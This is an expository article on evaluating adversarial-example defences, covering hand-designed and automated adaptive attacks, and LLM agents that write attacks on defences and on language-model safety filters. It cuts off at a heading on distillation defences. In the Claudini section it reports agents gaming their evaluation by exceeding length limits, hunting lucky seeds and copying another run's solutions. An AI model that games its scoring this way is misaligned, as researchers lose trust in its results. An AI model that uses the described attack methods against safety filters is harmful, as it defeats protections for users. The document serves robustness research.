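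Readers who come across Sabre may not learn about the re-evaluation. Patras's publications page still listed the paper in late 2025 without mentioning the re-evaluation, although researchers rarely annotate such lists. An AI-written review of the conference talk by Diallo and Patras calls the defence "genuinely impactful and well-engineered" and does not mention the attacks.

New defences still filter their inputs. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters Achieve Supralinear and Scalable Adversarial* (2026) adds random noise to an image and then smooths it with an edge-preserving filter. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack on RobustBench, so readers can compare the results with those of other models. But a bug in a defence's implementation can still give standard attacks bad gradients, and the added noise is a reason to run EOT as well.

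## Thirteen defences broken by attacks designed by hand

Each version of Sabre failed after a one-line change to its code. Most attacks take longer to find, and researchers seldom publish how they found them. In early 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, showed that all were weaker than their developers had reported, and described how they arrived at each attack.

The team chose defences from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and required each defence to illustrate a distinct idea. If two defences seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team took only one. They reported a result for every defence on their initial list, so they did not select for successful attacks. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) estimated that each recent conference had received between 50 and 100 defence papers. Because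 the thirteen are not a random sample, nobody can infer from them how many of the others would fail.

Nearly all the developers had run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Carlini counted only three papers without one. According to Tramèr and colleagues, adaptive attacks appeared in almost no defence papers in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The developers also released their code or supplied it on request. They knew what a good evaluation required, but their attacks were too weak.

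### Claimed and re-evaluated accuracy

The team kept to the threat model each paper had claimed, which was white-box in every case. The table gives accuracy under attack for five of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Original paper | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Disrupts gradients inside the network | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | 5% |
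| Ensemble diversity | Trains several models to differ | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | Blends each input with random other samples | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | Trains one detector for each category | 55% | 37% |

Some defences kept part of their accuracy. With mixup inference, the model's accuracy ended up close to the 42.5% it had without the defence. ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% accuracy, and the team concluded that its model was somewhat robust.

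EMPIR takes a majority vote of three models with different numerical precision. The EMPIR paper reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, but the attack in the re-evaluation reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of only 0.031. A larger budget cannot raise robust accuracy, so the original figure was at least 12 points too high.

Some attacks needed little more than better settings. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity ran PGD and similar attacks for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget $\varepsilon$, so a pixel could move by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, although the allowed range is $2\varepsilon$ wide. Tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. An attack published after the defence fooled the model on the remaining images.

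### k-Winners-Take-All

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaced ReLU, the usual activation function in neural networks, with k-WTA. ReLU sets negative values to zero, while k-WTA keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer produces the values 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the next layer receives 5, 0, 3.02 and 0. Because that layer applies different weights to the second and third positions, the network's output jumps. A gradient computed before the jump is not a reliable way to predict the output after it.

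On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ReLU kept 43.6% accuracy under the strongest attack that Xiao and colleagues tried. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA, set to keep a tenth of the values in each layer, raised this to 50.7%. Without adversarial training, k-WTA raised accuracy from 0% to 13.1%.

Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper for reasons the original attacks might have failed. Xiao and colleagues openly aimed to make gradients useless. They argued that BPDA would not work either, because they knew of no smooth substitute for k-WTA, and the errors of any substitute would accumulate from layer to layer. They also checked for a common sign of misleading gradients, black-box attacks that do better than white-box ones, and did not find it. But their black-box attacks only transferred images from other models, and none used the defended model's own scores to guide the search.

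The team's hypothesis was that they could smooth the whole model instead of each layer. The jumps behave almost like random noise, so averaging over many nearby images should reveal the underlying slope. This is the idea behind EOT, although k-WTA contains no randomness. The attacker supplies it, by adding a small random change $\delta$ to the image and averaging the loss:

$$\bar L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

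Because $\bar L$ has no abrupt jumps, it has a usable gradient, and no layer needs a substitute, so no errors accumulate.

According to Mahmood and colleagues, the team also ran PGD with 400 iterations. The attack in the conference paper reduced accuracy to 0.16% in only 100 steps, so a longer run does not explain its strength. At each step, it estimated the smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image, or two million per image in total.

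Adversarial training without k-WTA produces a far more robust model, so the new activation had made the model worse. This is probably because a model can't learn to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training can't find them. The team found the same problem in the version of ME-Net that its developers had combined with adversarial training.

Even this account leaves it unclear how the team estimated the gradient. In the conference paper, they say they used finite differences, which means comparing the model's outputs at nearby points, but the formula in the full version averages gradients. The two methods can give different answers when a function jumps. On a staircase, the gradient is zero on every step, so the average gradient is zero too, but comparing heights shows that the staircase rises. The pieces of a k-WTA network are sloped, so averaged gradients contain some information,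 but they still miss the jumps.

Finite differences also require less access than averaging gradients, because they need only the model's scores and not its weights. Mahmood and colleagues understood the attack as gradient averaging, and wrote that the team had suggested an attack using only queries but had not tested it. The break is valid either way, because the defence claimed to resist an attacker who has the weights. A reader would have to check the released code to find out whether an attacker without the weights could have done the same.

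### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019, *The Odds are Odd*) proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's raw scores (logits) change. They had observed that noise tends to move the logits of an adversarial example back towards the correct label, while those of an ordinary image move in no particular direction. The detector flags an image if the movement towards a label other than the predicted one exceeds a threshold.

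On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99% of images altered by ordinary PGD and flagged fewer than 1% of unaltered ones. Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of the altered images, with 4.5% false alarms. Roth and colleagues also tried sending gradients through the statistical test itself, but this attack worked less well.

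They wrote that even an attacker aware of the defence could not evade the detector, but their figures contradict this. The detector missed 28.6% of the altered images, and the classifier labelled only 2.8% of altered images correctly, so at least about 26% must have fooled both.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack had the wrong objective. Ordinary images have a typical sensitivity to noise, and existing attacks produce images that are either too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Attacks that minimise the size of the change, such as C&W, produce images on which a little noise undoes the effect. PGD produces images that noise affects too little. Roth and colleagues averaged over noise, which optimises for an image that stays misclassified, but not for one that responds to noise as an ordinary image does.

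The team therefore chose an ordinary image $x^*$ from another category and altered $x$ until the model gave it nearly the same scores:

$$\min_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)}\;\big\|z(x')-z(x^*)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z$ is the list of logits. If the scores of a cat picture match those of a real dog picture, the classifier answers "dog", and the detector has less reason to flag it.

This first version left 17% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. It matched the scores without noise, but the detector also uses scores with noise. When the team added EOT to average over the noise, accuracy dropped to 0%. Averaging alone had not been enough when Roth and colleagues tried it. Someone who saw only the final attack would not know how much each part had contributed.

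### The record of the search

Tramèr and colleagues complained that earlier work on breaking defences usually presented only the final attack, not how its authors had found it or what else they had tried. They suspected this was one reason developers reused old adaptive attacks without changing them to suit a new defence.

Roth and colleagues' *The Odds are Odd*, for example, took its noise-averaging attack from Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which had used it to defeat a different detector. Carlini and Wagner had published their code, so anyone could rerun the attack, but code for attacking one detector does not show readers how to design an attack on another.

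Tramèr and colleagues described each evaluation in the order they carried it out. They explained how the defence worked and why they chose it, then gave their first hypotheses and experiments, the final attack and the lessons they drew. They said they had not rewritten these accounts with hindsight, and invited readers to stop before each attack and think of their own. They released the code for all the attacks. The conference version moved the full accounts to an appendix, and one reviewer found the attacks hard to understand without it.

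A written account still includes only what its writers choose to mention. Carlini (2020) went further in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, publishing a keystroke-by-keystroke recording of an attack on another defence. The recording runs for two and a half hours, from first opening the code to the final break. Carlini wrote that each of the thirteen earlier attacks had taken about as long.

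The honeypot defence trains a hidden weakness into the network. Attacks tend to find this weakness, and a detector then recognises the pattern it produces inside the network. Carlini began with a common formula,

$$\max_{\delta}\; L_{\text{class}}(x+\delta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{detect}}(x+\delta),$$

in which the first term rewards fooling the classifier, the second penalises resembling the pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. He adjusted $\lambda$ by hand. Five was too small, ten was too large, and eight worked.

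The developers had measured their detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. Guessing gives 0.5. They reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, but Carlini's first attack reduced it to 0.46. He then noticed that fooling the classifier and evading the detector often required opposite changes to the image, so one step undid the last. His second attack reduced the AUC to 0.02. Whenever the image already fooled the classifier, the next step aimed to evade the detector. Otherwise, the step aimed to fool the classifier, leaving out the part of the change that would have made the image easier to detect.

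The developers had already tried the first formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them. Two teams used the same formula on the same defence and reached opposite conclusions, so the formula alone evidently did not fully describe the attack.

### Verifying a break and verifying robustness

When people say that a model is not robust on an image, they claim that one successful alteration exists. When they say that it is robust, they make a claim about every alteration the attacker may submit:

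$$\exists\,x'\in\mathcal{S}(x):\ f(x')\neq y \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \forall\,x'\in\mathcal{S}(x):\ f(x')=y .$$

We can settle the first claim by measuring the altered image's distance from the original and running the model on it, so Carlini's choice of $\lambda$ by hand does not weaken the break.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publication and offered them code or altered images. Twelve teams confirmed the results, and one did not respond. Carlini and four other researchers ran the same check after attacking a version of the honeypot defence that ignored a random sample of neurons. According to *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), the attack succeeded on 100% of images, compared with the 2% originally reported. They had converted the model to different software, which could have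 changed its behaviour, so they shared their results with the developers, who confirmed that the images evaded detection.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Let $r$ be the probability, before any attack, that a model is robust on some image, and let $p$ be the chance that the search would find an adversarial example if there were one. After the search fails, the probability that the model is robust is

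$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)(1-p)}.$$

If $r$ is 10% and the search is excellent, with $p$ at 99%, the probability rises to 92%. It rises only to 18% if $p$ is 50%, and to 10.4% if $p$ is 4%. Developers who write only that their adaptive attack failed give readers no way to estimate $p$.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) tests whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. For each image, the test replaces the model's last layer with one that separates images close to the original from images at the edge of the allowed perturbation budget. Each edge image is then an adversarial example by construction. The test runs the original attack on this modified model, and the attack passes if it finds an adversarial example at least 95% of the time.

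They applied this test to thirteen published defences, some of which were also in the 2020 study. The original attacks on eleven of them failed it. In one case, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time, because a bug let some layers keep updating their internal averages during the attack, which changed the model. With those layers frozen and PGD increased from 20 steps to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

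Stronger attacks had broken all thirteen defences, but four of those attacks also failed the test. These four were strong enough to show that the defences they broke were weak, but their failure to break another defence would not have been evidence that it was robust.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a flawed attack can also pass. EMPIR's original attack got a perfect score despite a serious mistake: it moved images away from the label the model had predicted instead of the correct label. On images the model already misclassified, the attack therefore sometimes corrected the error. The test could not reveal this because its modified models classify every original image correctly. For another defence, the test was so easy that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

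Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. They argue that a critic who finds a faulty evaluation should not have to break the defence, just as one who finds a faulty line in a proof doesn't have to disprove the theorem. That seems right, as long as nobody concludes from the faulty evaluation that the defence is weak.

A full description matters more because the people who report failed attacks usually developed the defence. Carlini pointed out that someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, since conferences rarely publish negative results. He did not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. A failed attack counts as evidence only if the developers state its loss function, step size, number of steps and restarts, how they chose these settings, and which alternatives they tried. The step size and number of steps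 were enough to expose the problem with ensemble diversity.

Athalye and colleagues add that the last adaptive attack has to come after the last change to the defence. They compare this attack to the test data that researchers set aside until a model is finished.

### How a break can mislead

A successful adversarial example is easy to verify, but a percentage based on many of them can still be wrong. An attacker working by hand might choose the easiest images. Suppose the developers claim 50% accuracy on 1,000 test images, and a critic presents adversarial examples for 100 of them. Those examples prove only that accuracy is at most 90%. To refute the claim, the critic must show that the model gets more than 500 of the images wrong, with or without an attack.

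A random sample can be much smaller. If a critic draws 100 images at random and fools the model on all of them, robust accuracy is very unlikely to exceed 3%, because a model with 3% robust accuracy would classify at least one of the 100 correctly under attack about 95% of the time. But the critic has to draw the sample before the attack and report every image in it.

The alteration may also slightly exceed the budget when software rounds the pixels to whole steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. A budget of 0.031 equals 7.9 steps, so a change that uses the full budget can be rounded up to 8. Rounding can also undo the attack. Evaluators should therefore check the saved image rather than the values inside the attack program.

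The adversarially trained k-WTA model misclassified 21.1% of unaltered images. Those images count as errors in robust accuracy, but a critic who counted them as successful attacks would exaggerate the attack's effect. The checker therefore needs the original image and its correct label as well as the altered image.

Detectors and randomised defences need further checks. A detector can catch more attacks if its developers accept more false alarms, so an evaluator has to test it at a comparable false-alarm rate. Zimmermann and colleagues used a rate of 5% for the three detectors they tested. *The Odds are Odd* adds new noise on every run, so an evaluator should run each image several times.

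These checks require the original and altered images, the correct labels, the model and the settings of any detector, but not knowledge of how the attacker found the images. If the attackers publish only a percentage and a few striking pictures, readers have to trust them as much as they would developers who report that an attack failed.

### Whether people must design the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool could fully evaluate a defence. They repeated the usual objection to fixed attacks, that someone can build a weak defence to stop any one of them. They also compared their results with AutoAttack's on four of the same defences. AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that they had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors.

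A program might still be able to study a new defence and design an attack for it. The comparison does not rule this out, and researchers have since automated part of that work. The team also wrote that they needed only well-known techniques, so much of the task was choosing and combining existing methods, which a program can at least attempt.

A reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues agreed with the claim in general but asked how many of the thirteen defences needed a carefully designed attack, since better PGD settings had broken several. Ensemble diversity is the clearest example of these. A program could have tried larger steps, more steps and more restarts without any analysis of the defence.

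Temporal dependency, a defence for speech recognition, was harder to break. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and flags the recording if the result differs from the start of the full transcription. Its developers had tried three adaptive attacks, including one close to the team's own first idea. That attack did not always succeed even with no limit on the change to the recording, which convinced the team that it contained an error.

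The team's most important correction was to aim for the shortened recording to produce the beginning of the sentence that the attacker wants from the full recording. They kept this goal throughout the attack, because the model's current transcription of the full recording could be wrong at any point. With several smaller corrections, this raised the success rate to 100%. The median change to the recording was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a model without the defence.

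## Attempts to automate the design of attacks

In February 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which tests every model in the same way. Croce and Hein had noticed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 checklist could get their evaluations wrong, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without new settings for each defence.

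### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong, as it did with ensemble diversity. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of twice the budget, which is the full width of the allowed range, and checks progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the first check comes after 22 steps and later checks come at shorter intervals. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving it, the attack continues from the best image so far.

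The choice of loss can also hide adversarial examples. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model is almost certain, the computer rounds this probability to 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. A developer can cause this without changing a single prediction, simply by multiplying all the model's raw scores by a large number. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

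$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$, $y$ is the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change the loss.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and then with a version of the DLR loss that targets each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. Croce and Hein fixed the suite's settings, such as the 75% threshold, for all models and datasets, so the user has nothing to tune.

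AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For the remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported for 13 of the models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For nine randomised models, the attack averaged 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven.

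No single attack in the suite would have been enough. One model's accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. On a k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) model, FAB fooled the classifier on no additional images, while Square Attack alone reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with 52.4% in the original paper and the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with an attack designed by hand.

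Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It remains popular, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings and varied attacks. AutoAttack can still fail badly, as it did against random transformations.

### A search over attack components

Yao, Bielik and colleagues broke existing hand-designed attacks into components and wrote a program that searches for good combinations (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, 2021). The components include eight basic attacks with their settings, a range of loss functions, and changes to the model that make it easier to attack.

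The program starts by changing the model. It tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size. It also tries three substitutes for a layer on the backward pass: ignoring the layer, a very simple network, and a slightly larger one. Previously, users of BPDA chose the substitute themselves. With thermometer encoding, the model kept 18.5% accuracy when the attack ignored the layer and 3.7% when it used the larger network. The program uses the changed model only to compute altered images, and counts a success only if the image also fools the original model.

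It then tests 64 attacks on 100 images, using earlier results to choose which settings to try next. It retests the best 16 on 200 images and the best four on 400. The best of those four becomes the first attack in a sequence of three, and the program chooses each later attack using the images on which the earlier ones failed.

Yao and colleagues compared this search with AutoAttack on 24 models. On ten of them, the search lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack did. The table includes three defences that people had also attacked by hand.

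| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| A detector from 2019 | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| A detector from 2020 | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |

For k-WTA, Yao and colleagues first removed the type of attack that had already worked when designed by hand, to see whether the program could find another. On the 2020 detector, the program beat the developers' own adaptive attack, although it needed a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. AutoAttack's 5.40% on k-WTA is well below the 18.50% that Croce and Hein found at almost the same budget, which suggests that the two groups used different models or different versions of AutoAttack.

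The search gained almost nothing on five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, where its results were within 0.08 points of AutoAttack's. Those models had no unusual component for a tailored attack to exploit.

Three runs of the search on the same model gave results with a standard deviation below 0.2 points, but the time limit could have a large effect. On a k-WTA model with a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 64.91%. The search reduced it to 63.56% when each attack had at most three seconds per image, and to 17.70% when it had 30. A developer who saw only the first two figures would have seen two automatic methods agree closely, even though both overestimated robust accuracy by more than 45 points.

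Yao and colleagues automated the trial and error of combining components into adaptive attacks, which was much of what Tramèr and colleagues had done by hand. They said that this was only part of the design work, because people must still invent the components.

### Dummy classes and an attack with the wrong goal

A fixed suite also relies on an assumption about what counts as a successful attack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a group of defences for which AutoAttack's assumption is false.

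A classifier with $K$ classes normally produces $K$ scores. These defences produce $2K$, because they add a dummy class for each real one. During training, the model learns to label an ordinary picture of a cat "cat" and an altered one "dummy cat". At test time, the defence converts a prediction of "dummy cat" to "cat".

Suppose that "cat" scores 5, "dummy cat" 3 and "dog" 2. AutoAttack tries to make any other label score higher than "cat". The easiest way is usually to raise "dummy cat", because training has taught the model to move altered images in that direction. If the attack brings "cat" down to 4 and "dummy cat" up to 6, it has reached its goal, but the defence still answers "cat". Yu and colleagues call the dummy class a "safe sink". The attacker actually needs some other label to beat both:

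$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i\;>\;\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K}),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $y+K$ is its dummy. Their attack, DAWA, therefore pushes both scores down at once. It gives the correct label's part of the loss the weight

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

and the dummy's part the weight $1-\alpha$, so that most of the effort goes into whichever of the two is higher. The constant $c$ determines how sharply the weight switches between them.

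The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 for dummy classes combined with three kinds of adversarial training. The longer version of DAWA also targets specific wrong labels.

| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
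| Consistency training | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

On the first defence, DAWA outperformed the whole of AutoAttack after three steps, although AutoAttack takes about 4,900. More computing power would therefore have done little to improve an attack with the wrong objective. All three defences end up with lower accuracy than the 44.04% that the original model of Mądry and colleagues retained under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, though the networks differ.

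An evaluator could also repair AutoAttack by replacing each pair of scores with the higher of the two, which gives the attack ten labels and the right goal. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output is not enough, and found that a gradual change of weight worked better than an abrupt switch. Either remedy depends on knowing how the defence turns its scores into an answer. The program of Yao and colleagues might have avoided the sink without that knowledge, because one of its loss functions matches the scores of a real picture, as the attack on *The Odds are Odd* did. A real dog picture scores high on "dog" and low on both "cat" and "dummy cat".

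### AI-Guardian and code written by GPT-4

A language model can write a loss function that isn't in any library. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) had GPT-4 write all the code for an attack on AI-Guardian, a published defence. He chose it because its evaluation contained impossible figures, which made it look easy to break.

AI-Guardian overwrites certain pixels of every image with a fixed pattern. Its classifier labels ordinary images correctly but gives images with the pattern a different label, determined by a shuffled list of the categories. The defence then reverses the shuffle to get the final label. It keeps the choice of pixels, the pattern and the shuffle secret. The attacker has the classifier's weights and can query the finished system for its scores.

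Carlini recovered each secret separately.

- **The overwritten pixels.** He changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed exactly the same, the defence was overwriting that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this took 785 queries, including one for the unchanged image.
- **The shuffle.** This took no queries. For every pair of categories, a ten-step search looked for a single change that would turn images of one into the other. The easiest target for each category was the one the shuffle assigned to it, because the classifier had learned to make that switch.
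- **The pattern.** He adjusted a guessed pattern by gradient descent until the classifier's scores matched those of the finished system, reusing the answers to earlier queries.

Each step worked perfectly on 100 models that Carlini had trained with random secrets. On the developers' own MNIST model, with a budget of 0.25, the attack produced the label he wanted 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. The AI-Guardian paper had claimed 98% robustness. Its developers accepted that the attack worked.

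The paper never defined the keyspace, and only suggested that users "try different patterns". Carlini objected that drawing a new key was therefore not a mechanical procedure. One evaluator might choose every pixel of the pattern at random and another might use a logo, and they would be testing different defences under the same name. An attack that recovers the key works however the key was chosen. But without a defined keyspace, nobody could measure the defence's average accuracy over its keys, or check a claim that a particular key was unusually weak.

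Carlini, not GPT-4, supplied the ideas for this attack. He also fixed simple bugs himself and thought he could have written the code faster without help. He published the whole conversation, including the false starts. At one point he asked GPT-4 to recover the pattern before he had the shuffle, which could not work. GPT-4 wrote the code, which ran correctly, without pointing out the problem.

### Exercises and real research code

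Two years later, *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether language models could design and run attacks on their own. Carlini and colleagues collected 75 implementations of defences, 51 from research code and 24 tidy versions that Google had published as exercises for people learning to evaluate defences. The model receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of them. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

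General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built a specialised agent. It first gets the defence to run on an image, then makes every part of the defence differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and finally runs a full iterative attack.

| Model | Exercises broken (of 24) | Research code broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 (75%) | 6 (12%) |
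| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 (54%) | 11 (about 21%) |

The paper is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on research code. The abstract gives a success rate of 13%, while a graph caption gives the number of broken defences as 9. By either figure, the agent was several times more successful on the exercises. The newer model did better on research code but worse on the exercises, so a test on exercises alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

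Most failures occurred before the attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack worked on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. Many of the agent's difficulties were therefore with software, and are weak evidence of whether it could have thought of the right attack. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack does not prove the published defence is weak, because they may have simplified the defence or used poor settings.

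### Agents that invent attack algorithms

These results come from models that are now several generations old. *Claudini* (2026) gave newer agents the harder task of inventing better attack algorithms. The algorithms target language models and require access to their weights. Each agent started with 33 published methods and their scores. It then repeatedly proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it within a fixed computing budget and studied the result.

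Against one safety filter, the best published method succeeded on 48% of test requests and the best method from Claude Opus 4.6 on 80%. Against a model trained to resist such attacks, the agents' best methods succeeded every time, although the agents had developed them on other models and for a different task. The best published method reached 82%, even after an automatic search had tuned its settings.

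As with the thirteen attacks designed by hand, most progress came from combining and tuning existing methods, with only a few new ideas.

The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions, one began to exceed the allowed length of the attack text and to search for lucky random seeds, which improved its score during development but not on the final test. Another agent copied solutions from a different run on the same computers, so the researchers stopped it and restarted from an earlier point. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that was valid but produced no useful algorithm, so the researchers told the model not to use it.

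The 2020 view still holds for fixed attack suites, as the dummy classes showed six years later, but no longer for programs that can change their attack in response to the defence. Yao and colleagues had automated part of that work by 2021, and agents can now write attacks that beat the best published by people. People still define success, set the limits and check for cheating. Some targets do not need a new attack. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models with examples made by running ordinary PGD on publicly available models.

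*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least have to survive attacks designed by agents. This is reasonable because an agent costs far less than an expert's time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

### Repeating an agent's attack

Once an agent has written an attack program, anyone can run it as mechanically as AutoAttack on new images or on a modified defence. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, also reuses finished attacks. GPT-5.4 prepares attacks for each defence under comparison, and the researchers then replay them unchanged against that defence only. But a fixed attack no longer adapts, so a fair test of a changed defence requires a new search. Other groups must therefore be able to repeat the search as well as run the program.

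Repeating an automated search is unlikely to produce exactly the same attack. Two *Claudini* runs with the same model and task produced very different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%. A group that repeats a search should expect only a similar success rate, and even that depends on several details that the original researchers have to record.

The most important detail is the exact model. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports contests in which one language model attacks another over several turns. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 105.

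| Attacker | Opus defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini | 7 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini would have looked equally secure if GPT-5.4 had been the only attacker, but Gemini's attacks succeeded more than three times as often against Gemini as against GPT-5.4. A report that describes the attacker only as "an AI agent" therefore omits a detail that can change the result, namely which model was used. Naming the model may not be enough in the long run, because a company can withdraw it.

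The prompt and the starting material also affect the result. In one *Claudini* experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error measure to 0.12 when given all 33 published methods, but only to 2.12 when given one method and internet access. Researchers should also record every human intervention, such as steering the agent away from a dead end, because a second group may not provide the same help. Carlini's published conversation with GPT-4 is a good example of such a record.

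The remaining details are the computing budget and the number of attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows the attacker up to ten rounds of queries and carries nothing over from one page or defence to the next. An agent with a 20% chance of breaking a defence in one run will probably succeed at least once in ten runs. If the researchers report only the successful run, the break is still valid, but a group that tries once will probably fail to repeat it.

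This record matters even more for failed attempts, because confidence in a defence after a failed search should depend on $p$, the chance that the search would have found an attack if there was one. Researchers usually have to guess $p$ for a human expert, but they can estimate it for an agent by running the same agent on defences already known to be weak.

The *AutoAdvExBench* success rates can serve as rough values of $p$, although some of its defences may be robust. The best rates are 75% on exercises and 21% on research code. Suppose a defence has a 10% chance of being robust before the test. If an agent fails to break it, that chance rises to 31% when $p$ is 75%, but only to 12% when $p$ is 21%. Developers who measured their agent on tidy exercises would therefore greatly overestimate the chance that their defence is robust if the agent failed on their own code.

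The agent must also not have learned the published attacks in training. Carlini and colleagues found that their models did no better even when given the published attack, but more capable models may well be able to use it. A trustworthy estimate of $p$ therefore requires weak defences whose attacks were published after the model's training cutoff.

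## Language-model defences with unstated attacker access

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. With language models, someone sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student on the replies. Replies that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful, because the student learns how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. Many companies sell access to their models only through an API, which lets customers' programs send prompts and receive text. These companies regard unauthorised distillation as theft and warn that the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

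Some defences alter a teacher model's text so that a student model learns less from it. The defender makes the alterations and the attacker trains on the altered text, the reverse of the situation with images, but a claim that such a defence works still needs a threat model. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that these defences have no shared threat model. Most evaluations had tested only an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back.

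### Antidistillation sampling

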